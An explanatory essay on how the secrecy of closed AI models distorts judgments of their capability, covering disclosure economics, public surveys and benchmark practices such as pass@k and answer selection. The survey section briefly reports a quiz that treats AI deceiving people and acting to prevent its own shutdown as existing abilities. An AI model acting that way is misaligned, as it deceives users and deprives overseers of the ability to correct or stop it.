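# Closed AI models: how secrecy distorts judgments of capability, and how to check them

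## What is hidden in a closed model, and why

A closed AI model is one that outsiders can use only through an interface its developer controls. They type a request into an app, or send it from their own software through an API (a programming interface), and get text back. They never get the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are closed models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

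*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model more exactly, as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and emits text. The hidden procedure may contain one or more language models, steps before and after them, and other components. This is broader than what most people mean by "model", so it helps to distinguish several terms. A model, strictly, is one trained network with a fixed set of weights. A system is everything between the user's input and the output. A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is software that calls a model repeatedly and manages its memory, tools and checks. A router selects which of several models answers a request. A sub-model call is a call the system makes to another model while producing one answer.

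### The path of a request

Suppose that in June 2026 a biologist opened Claude's app and chose Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released as its strongest model for the general public. The biologist then pasted in a lab protocol and asked why the experiment had failed.

The model would have received more text than the biologist typed. Chat services put standing instructions from the provider, called a system prompt, before the conversation, and some add material from the user's earlier chats. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the vast majority of chat products keep this prompt secret, and Claude is one of the few whose provider publishes any of it. Language models are very sensitive to small changes in wording, so a difference between two products may come from instructions that no user has read.

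Anthropic then screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. At launch, Anthropic said that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs) would go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The biology filter was broad enough to catch most questions in the field, so Opus 4.8 would probably have answered the biologist, and the app would have shown a notice saying so. In the API, the system blocks the request by default and returns a category of refusal, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Developers can opt in to automatic substitution, which the response then records. Anthropic put the share of sessions with any diversion below 5%. Only Anthropic sees how close an unflagged request came to tripping the filter.

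Users knew about these diversions because Anthropic chose to announce them. At first, it chose not to tell users when safeguards affected their requests about building frontier AI models. The original system card, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes at length, described safeguards that would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers worse by altering the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it ran (a "steering vector"), or fine-tuning a small number of its weights. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) put the affected share of traffic at about 0.03%. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis and others called the practice "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised two days after the launch, as The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude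 Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reported, and switched to a visible fallback. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on the design of a training pipeline in those two days may have measured a deliberately weakened configuration without any sign of it in the output.

Routers also send requests to different models depending on difficulty and cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including when users switched models manually. After users reached their usage limits, "mini" versions handled their requests. Fortune (2025) listed five variants under the GPT-5 name. Two people asking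 GPT-5 the same question on the same afternoon could therefore get answers from different models. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to merge these abilities into a single model, so this description of GPT-5 in August 2025 may not apply to later products.

Whichever model gets the request repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a decoding rule picks one. The provider can record all of those probabilities, but the user gets only the chosen tokens and, through some APIs, a few of the probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues add that providers generally do not state the decoding rule and rarely, if ever, disclose quantization (rounding the weights to save computation), although both can change the output.

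Current models write a reasoning trace while they work on a problem, but providers usually hide it or show only a summary, so users never see many of the tokens. The trace also varies in length. Fable 5 adjusts its reasoning to the prompt and has five effort levels, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, so the same weights may do a little reasoning on a question or a lot. Anthropic's staff, who can read the traces, report that the newer model's reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier ones, but a user who sees only a summary cannot check this.

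The system may also search the web, run code, or hand parts of the job to subagents, which are further model calls that run side by side. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that, according to Anthropic, a later model, Claude Opus 5, delegates to subagents better when it isn't instructed to. Tools also affect results. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a language model did better at arithmetic with a calculator than without one, and a user who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model used a calculator. Further filters may then edit or block the answer, and providers generally don't document them.

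An outsider cannot reliably attribute the behaviour of a closed AI system to the language model inside it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem and see no reliable remedy at present. A provider could remedy it by hosting a bare model, as OpenAI once did with the original GPT-3.

### Three questions inside "how capable is it?"

Someone who asks how capable Fable 5 is may want to know what the trained network does in a single call. A customer more likely wants to know what the product does. A security official may instead want to know what anyone could get the network to do with the best scaffold.

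Anthropic's product line shows how much the first two can differ. The company offers the weights of Fable 5 to a small group of vetted partners under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its answers come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, again describes one model in two configurations.

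A product can also change even if its weights stay the same. In August 2026, Anthropic retuned the biology filter and cut its blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The biologist's question might have gone to Opus 4.8 in June and to Fable 5 in September. Anthropic defended the broad early filter by saying that the alternative was to delay general access while it continued its research on safeguards.

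Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity. In one set of results that DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 had a composite pass rate of 22.0%, behind the 24.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 the rate was 17.6%. The article argues that a score without the classifiers describes a version the public cannot reach, while a score with them describes a changing system. Both points are right, but both scores are still useful. A hospital choosing software needs the score with the classifiers, while anyone worried about theft needs the score without them, since a thief who copies the weights does not have to run the classifiers. Comparisons that mix the two kinds of score are misleading. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) places an open-weight model two points behind Fable 5 on a widely used index, and notes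 that the index scores Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks. The open-weight model could therefore be more than two points behind the underlying network.

There is no final answer to which scaffold is best, because somebody may build a better one next month. The answer also depends on the model. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with helper software that gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. A success does at least set a minimum for what a system can do. Michaelov and colleagues think closed models are unsuitable for most comparisons, but accept them as existence proofs, because a result that others can check shows that some system can do the task, whichever part of the system is responsible.

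### Why providers keep quiet

Leading developers used to publish more. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's number of parameters (175 billion), its architecture and its mixture of training data. The turning point was the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, which reported test results and risks at length but withheld the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the computing power used in training, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It also said that it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

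Competition needs little explaining. A training recipe costs a great deal to discover and much less to copy.

Safety is a more complicated reason for secrecy, because it justifies some kinds better than others. Anthropic argues that models of Fable 5's class could give real help to people planning cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. That is a good reason to keep the weights private, since anyone who held them could run the model without its filters, but a poor reason to withhold a parameter count, which would help nobody make a weapon. In defending its restrictions on frontier AI development, Anthropic also wrote that it feared speeding up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". On that view, almost any technical detail is dangerous in the hands of a less careful rival. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and Interconnects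 interpreted the hidden safeguards as an attempt to do that. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart, because either would lead a company to withhold the same information.

Companies also worry that competitors will copy a model by training on its outputs, especially its reasoning traces. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and that such copies could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards. Interconnects assumes that reasoning traces are especially useful for this training, which would explain why companies hide them. It also criticizes Anthropic for publishing too few facts for outsiders to judge its claims.

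Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, legal exposure is one that outsiders have to infer, because neither the GPT-4 report nor Anthropic's launch post mentions it. The circumstantial evidence is decent, though. Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that authors brought over the use of their books, for $1.5 billion, and a company that lists its training sources gives future plaintiffs information they could use to start a case.

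### How much companies disclose now

The most systematic record is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. They score large AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Several match stages in the path of a request: whether the company discloses the system prompt, the intermediate tokens (the reasoning trace), the quantization of the model it serves, and any other models it derived that model from. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025), scored 13 companies and sorted them into three groups.

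| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The mean score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the fall since 2024 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, made several of them harder to meet, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Still, some of the fall reflects a real decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74%.

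For judging capability, a company's total transparency score matters less than which topics it scored zero on. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI zero for information about the model itself, which includes basics such as size, components and architecture. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics across the field. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores.

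DeepSeek and Alibaba release open weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the index, so open weights do not guarantee openness about anything else. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because corporate buyers ask more questions. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. IBM's score partly supports this, since it shows that a commercial developer can publish nearly everything the index covers. But IBM is not racing to build the most capable model, and the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, all landed in the middle group.

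Some governments now require certain disclosures by law, but the 2026 releases have followed the same pattern. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, nearly all of them on tests, risks and safeguards. It describes the make-up of the training data in one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. In *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as "undisclosed".

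## How nondisclosure misleads people about capability

Secrecy about a closed system can lead some people to overestimate it and others to underestimate it, because they can't see what produced the output they're judging. Someone who watches a polished demonstration may think too highly of the model behind it, while someone who gets a bad answer from a free chatbot may think too little of the same company's best system.

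### Why a model can look stronger than it is

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini, a new family of AI models, and published a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In it, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under cups and plays rock, paper, scissors, while a synthetic voice comments and answers questions almost at once. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, then added the speech, but the video makes it look as if the model is watching live and talking. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that it had used still frames and typed prompts.

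In Google's video, the model seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from hand movements alone. The prompts published on Google's developer blog show that it actually received three pictures of a hand together, with a hint that they showed a game. Google's staff correctly told critics that the prompts and outputs were real, but viewers had still credited the model with work that people had done, such as picking the frames and writing the hint.

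Software can also do the hidden work. Suppose a coding product writes a hundred candidate programs, tests them all and returns one that passes. The customer sees a correct program and concludes that the model writes correct programs, although most of its attempts may have failed. This is the credit assignment problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe. People usually give the model too much credit, because they know its name and have never heard of the software that tests its output.

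Demonstrations also leave out failures. A developer can run a prompt as often as it likes before filming, and with enough attempts even an unreliable system will produce something impressive. A correct answer may also come from memory, if the question or a close variant was in the training data (contamination). Outsiders could often check this by searching that data, but for most closed models they don't have access to it.

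*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) uses the term "performance anthropomorphism" for the last of these errors, in which people predict what an AI system can do the way they would for a person. They assume that a single ability drives performance on every task in a domain, so each success raises their estimate for the whole domain. They also assume that tasks which are hard for people are hard for AI. These assumptions usually work for humans, since a person who can solve a difficult geometry problem can almost certainly work out the change from a twenty-dollar bill. AI systems have a less familiar mix of strengths, so when one succeeds at a task people find hard, observers expect too much of it elsewhere. A developer that publishes only its system's most striking results gives observers many chances to make this mistake.

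### Why a model can look weaker than it is

The same habit can also make people underrate AI. When a chatbot fails at something a child could do, observers conclude that it must be even worse at harder things, but that conclusion is often unjustified.

They may also be judging the wrong model. Someone who got a "mini" version of GPT-5, or whose hard question the router classified as easy, might reasonably have told a friend that GPT-5 was bad at the task. The biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 would at least have seen a notice, but someone who later read the biologist's complaint about Fable 5 online probably wouldn't have known about the switch.

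Professional testers make a related mistake when they choose poor settings. A test run at low effort, without tools, or with a tight limit on answer length may measure much less than the model can do. If the developer doesn't say which settings produced its published score, an outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the outsider ran the test badly.

Finally, developers use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever doing so, and the public has no experience of those at all.

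A failure by a closed system is usually weaker evidence about the model's capability than a success, because the failure might come from a router, a filter, a system prompt or the tester rather than the model.

### What a rational observer should infer from silence

Observers can also treat the developer's silence as evidence. Since around 1980, economists have studied what a buyer should infer when a seller withholds information. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that under certain conditions sellers can't stay silent.

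Suppose the quality of AI models is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free. If all of them stay silent, buyers value each model at the average, 0.5. Every developer whose model is above 0.5 then gains by proving its quality. Once they do, the remaining models lie between 0 and 0.5, so buyers value them at 0.25. Now every developer above 0.25 gains by disclosing, which lowers buyers' estimate of the rest to 0.125, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with every developer disclosing, except perhaps the very worst, who has nothing to gain either way.

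Milgrom proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer orders more. The salesman may report the data, conceal them or be vague about them, but may not lie. Milgrom showed that in every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to each report, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase, because he gains nothing by hiding data from a buyer who assumes the worst about anything missing. The buyer is also suspicious of vague claims. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

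Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading an AI launch post. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable results that will fit, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. If a developer ran forty benchmarks and published its best eight scores, a reader following this rule would treat the eighth-best score as a ceiling on the other thirty-two. In Milgrom's model, however, the results are comparable draws from one distribution, whereas benchmarks differ in difficulty. The reader would also have to know that the developer ran forty benchmarks. Unlike Milgrom's buyer, readers of launch posts usually can't tell when results are being withheld.

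Disclosure by AI companies has not unravelled. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index scored zero for basic information about their models, and few people take that to mean that Google's or OpenAI's models are terrible. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), a review of the field by Dranove and Jin, already treated the question of why sellers don't disclose voluntarily through unravelling as one of the main theoretical ones.

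One answer is that disclosure costs something. Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia a year later analysed this case, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simple version of it. A developer now speaks only if proving its quality raises its value by more than the cost, *c*. The developer that is just indifferent has a quality *T* that satisfies

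*T* − *c* = the average quality of everyone below *T*.

The left side is what this developer keeps if it discloses, and the right side is what buyers will pay if it doesn't. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average quality below *T* is *T*/2. If disclosure costs 0.2, then *T* − 0.2 = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 0.4. Every developer below 0.4 stays silent, and buyers value all of them at 0.2.

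Buyers correctly estimate the average quality of the silent group's models but misjudge nearly every developer in it. They value each model at 0.2, whether it is worthless or worth 0.39, about twice as much as they think. The developer of the better model would like to correct them, but paying for proof would leave it with only 0.19, less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent. Silence therefore inflates some developers' reputations and deflates others', even though nobody in this economic model is gullible.

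Repeating the calculation with other costs shows how quickly silence loses its meaning.

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | What buyers think a silent developer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody (or only the very worst) | 0 |
| 0.1 | Everyone below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Everyone below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Everyone below 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | Everyone | 0.5 |

In the last row, buyers learn nothing from silence, because they would have guessed 0.5 anyway. A company can lose business by revealing a training recipe that rivals could copy, so its silence about the recipe is weak evidence that the recipe, or the model, is bad.

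Nondisclosure may not be evidence of weakness. Smith notes that critics of the model often object to its assumption that every firm loses the same amount by disclosing, whatever it reveals. A firm loses more by giving away a brilliant training method than a mediocre one. Smith also describes work by Alfred Wagenhofer (1990) on a firm whose good news would provoke another party to harm it, for example by entering its market. In some equilibria, such a firm discloses only middling news, so the firms that stay silent include the best as well as the worst.

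Competition also affects which facts a firm reveals. According to Smith, firms tend to publish good news that discourages competitors, such as proof of major technical progress, and to withhold good news that would help competitors. OpenAI's choices about what to include in its GPT-4 report fit this pattern, although safety concerns could also explain them.

Silence can also persist when disclosure is free, if the developer may have nothing to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. If there is an even chance that a developer never ran a certain test, and it can't prove that it didn't, buyers can't tell whether a silent developer has no result or is hiding a bad one. With the same spread of quality from 0 to 1, developers hide results below about 0.41, and buyers value silence at 0.41. Models with hidden results are worth only about half that on average, but buyers value silence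 more highly because some silent developers never ran the test.

Which of these explanations applies depends on what is missing. OpenAI knows how many parameters its models have, so if it doesn't publish the number, it must see some disadvantage in doing so. A company that doesn't report how much its training data overlaps with a benchmark may have found a bad result, or it may never have checked. Some facts are easy to reveal and would help no rival, such as how many attempts a demonstration took, or whether a person picked the best one. The developer almost certainly knows these facts, so when it leaves them out, Grossman's and Milgrom's original argument applies almost unchanged, and a reader should assume that the answer is unflattering.

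More disclosure isn't necessarily better. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal and found no support for making it mandatory. The example with a cost of 0.2 helps explain why. In it, 60% of developers pay to prove their quality, at an average cost of 0.12 per developer across the whole market. The average price doesn't change, because the gains of developers who disclose come entirely at the expense of the rest. But Jovanovic warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. The Gemini video shows that companies can mislead people without lying outright. Smith adds that when the cost of disclosure comes from helping competitors, society may gain what the firm loses.

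### Whether people discount silence enough

All of these models assume that buyers reason well about missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin tested that assumption in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and had to either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high guesses, so a sender with a low number had a reason to hide it.

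Because reporting was free, theory predicts that a sender with a 5 will report it, then one with a 4, and so on down, until receivers treat silence as proof of a 1. A naive receiver might instead treat silence as no information and guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 would then do better by hiding their number, and those hidden numbers would average 1.5, half the receiver's guess.

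Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the market only partly unravelled towards full disclosure. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about the hidden numbers. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

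The finding about feedback is the most relevant one for AI. Players who regularly learn what the hidden number was may become more suspicious. Customers of AI companies rarely get this feedback, since nobody tells them afterward how many takes a demonstration needed. Their position is closer to that of the receivers who stayed too trusting.

The experiment doesn't show how sceptical those customers should be. Nobody in the laboratory had an innocent reason to stay silent, so complete suspicion was correct. An AI company has several good reasons to keep its architecture private, and a customer who treated that secrecy as proof of a bad model would make the opposite mistake of being too suspicious. The experiment applies most directly to facts that a company could disclose without any disadvantage to itself.

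### What the public thinks AI can do

Recent surveys mostly suggest that the public underrates AI, although the evidence is patchy. One might expect the opposite if people are too trusting when developers disclose little. Few surveys compare what people think AI can do with what it has done in tests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of experts and the public, notes that little earlier work had systematically mapped their beliefs about AI.

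Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It surveyed 2,000 American adults and included a 16-item quiz on what AI could already do. Only 24% got 12 or more items right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Respondents did well on familiar uses such as film recommendations and translation, but just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer still its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. The pollster counted both as existing abilities, so many of the wrong answers were underestimates.

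The quiz is an imperfect measure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published the survey. The answer key also treats some debatable matters as settled. For example, it lists running a successful company as something AI can't do, which was a judgment about autumn 2025 and may not stay true. And a wrong answer about deception doesn't show that people underrate AI at ordinary work.

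Opinion polls cover more of that ordinary work, but they have no correct answers to check the responses against. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Americans still rated AI below people on every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 polls. But the share who said AI was worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people. Dislike of AI probably doesn't explain the low ratings. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, yet between 2023 and 2026 people became less likely to call it worse at these tasks.

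Driving has a good outside measure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Someone who thinks AI drives worse than people is wrong about Waymo's service where it operates, but may be right about AI driving the average car on a snowy country road. Gallup's question doesn't distinguish between these cases, and "AI" is even vaguer than the name of a closed product.

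People rate AI more highly on intellectual tasks. In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* asked 1,110 American adults to compare how well AI and humans answer three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

For all three, people who said they used AI a lot were more likely to call it better than humans than people who rarely or never used it. Heavy users are more likely to have used the stronger paid models, so experience may be correcting an underestimate. But people who already think well of AI also have more reason to use it, and a single poll can't separate these explanations. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 29% of the lowest scorers had never used AI tools, a higher share than among adults overall. The middle and top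 groups used AI about as much as everyone else, so heavier use does not seem to turn a moderate score into a high one.

There is also evidence that people overestimate AI, mostly in how much it helps. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports experiments in which people overestimated the benefits of using AI on simple tasks and misjudged how often they would use it. Almost nobody expected to ask AI for another word for "enjoy" or for the day that comes two days after Monday, but when given these tasks, 54% of participants used it for the first and more than 21% for the second. A person can therefore rate AI below humans in a poll and still use it for tasks they could do unaided in a few seconds.

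None of these surveys tested whether secrecy caused the errors. Some people pay little attention to AI, and publishing a parameter count wouldn't change their minds. They also may not notice how little they know. In Gallup's poll, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, compared with the 24% who had scored well on Bryson Gillette's quiz the year before.

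## Finding out what was tested: attempts, selection and human help

Anyone judging a particular claim about an AI system should first find out what the developer tested and how. Nine facts matter most:

1. The exact version of the model. One product name may cover several models, and a developer may test one version and release another.
2. Whether the public can use that version. If not, outsiders can't repeat the test.
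3. The tools. Web search or a program that runs code may have done part of the work.
4. The number of attempts at each task.
5. Who or what chose the answer shown, such as a person, a set of tests, a vote or another model.
6. Any human prompting after the first request, including hints, corrections and suggestions to try again.
7. The computing cost of each task.
8. The grader, and whether the grader works for the developer.
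9. The tasks that the system tried and the developer left out. When OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

Attempts and selection deserve particular attention, because they can turn a poor score into an excellent one without any change to the model.

### What repeated attempts do to a score

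Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 32 independent attempts will include at least one success about 97% of the time. The higher figure is only useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer among the 32. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes pass@*k* as the score of the best of *k* samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests.

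Nobody knows *p* in advance, so testers have to estimate pass@*k* from a sample. They could make *k* attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, *n*, counted the correct ones, *c*, and calculated

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only wrong answers. If a model gets one of ten attempts right, half of all groups of five include the right one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the measured 10% into the simpler formula would give 41%, because that shortcut is biased downwards.

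*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes independent attempts. It no longer applies if a person reads one attempt and uses it to improve the prompt for the next.

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula is also a mistake, because some problems are much harder than others. If a model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half never, its average is 10%. The formula then predicts that 32 attempts will solve 97% of the problems, but they will solve only about 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a real case in which a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. They solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

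### Choosing which answer to show

Chen and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on how its answer is chosen from many attempts. They gave Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing code, 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt each. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. But when the researchers chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved only 44.5%. About five-sixths of the gain from extra attempts therefore depended on using the tests to choose a program.

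Many checkers are also unreliable. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and the checker accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 90 of the 900 wrong answers, so only half of the answers it accepts are right.

More attempts can't raise that share. Iyengar gives a formula for a system that makes *N* attempts, submits one of the accepted answers at random, and submits nothing if the checker rejects them all. The chance that it submits a right answer is

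(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*),

where *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted (0.09 here) and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all (0.18).

| Attempts | Chance that at least one answer is right | Chance that the system submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

A developer who gave this system 32 attempts at each problem could truthfully report a pass@32 of 97%, although its customers would get a right answer only half the time.

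Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this limit in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They took programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran more thorough tests on them. Programs from weaker models were more likely to fail the second time. Some of those models therefore couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

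This problem mostly doesn't arise in formal mathematics, because a computer proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A proof that passes is correct whether the model found it on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth. The number of attempts still matters for judging how reliably, and at what cost, the system could do it again.

If there is no checker, a system can take a vote. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the system takes the majority of five independent answers. The chance that at least three are right is

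10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

Voting raises the score from 60% to about 68%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its score to about 32%, because the majority is usually wrong.

Voting also stops improving fairly soon as attempts are added. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that on two sets of mathematics problems, voting and the other selection methods it tested levelled off before 100 samples. In Iyengar's data, the accuracy of voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed near 43% even when the attempts included a right answer for 98% of the problems. Asking other models to judge the answers may not help much, since models often make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers on one benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

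*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@*k* for claims about capability, and never switching between them without saying so. Training that makes a model stick to its best approach may raise its score on a single attempt (pass@1) but lower its score over 64 attempts (pass@64), because the model stops trying unlikely approaches that occasionally work.

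### OpenAI's First Proof submission

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof to see whether AI systems could solve research problems without an expert's help (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They published ten questions from their own work on 5 February and kept their proofs encrypted until the night of 13 February. They gave two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, one attempt at each question per prompt and got correct proofs only for problems 9 and 10. They then invited anyone to try and asked for complete transcripts. Under their rules, a system shouldn't rely on people for mathematical ideas or for help isolating the core of a problem, but they did not enforce this. They also said that the questions were not yet a benchmark.

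OpenAI posted ten attempted proofs as the deadline passed. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which OpenAI published six days later, describes how the company produced them and answers many of the nine questions above.

The model was internal and still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that it solved problems 9 and 10 first and at least three more as training continued, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The proofs therefore came from several versions of the model, and the post doesn't show that any one version could have produced them all. Lee took the later successes as a sign that the model was getting smarter. That is plausible, but the later versions were also tried on problems that earlier ones had failed to solve, and repeated attempts would produce some extra successes even if the weights had never changed.

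OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. A suggestion like this can help a lot even if it contains no new mathematics. If a model picks at random from five strategies and only one can work, telling it which one to use makes it five times as likely to succeed.

For some attempts, OpenAI staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it. OpenAI said this was to make the reasoning easier to verify. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Google DeepMind's report on the same challenge, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) thought a proof improved this way could still be the AI's own, at least if a full transcript showed that the person had contributed no mathematical ideas. But they added that for problems this hard, only an expert would know which weak points to ask about.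 OpenAI can't fully meet the transcript condition because, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, its researchers didn't keep clear records. OpenAI later published prompts and examples meant to simulate what its staff had done.

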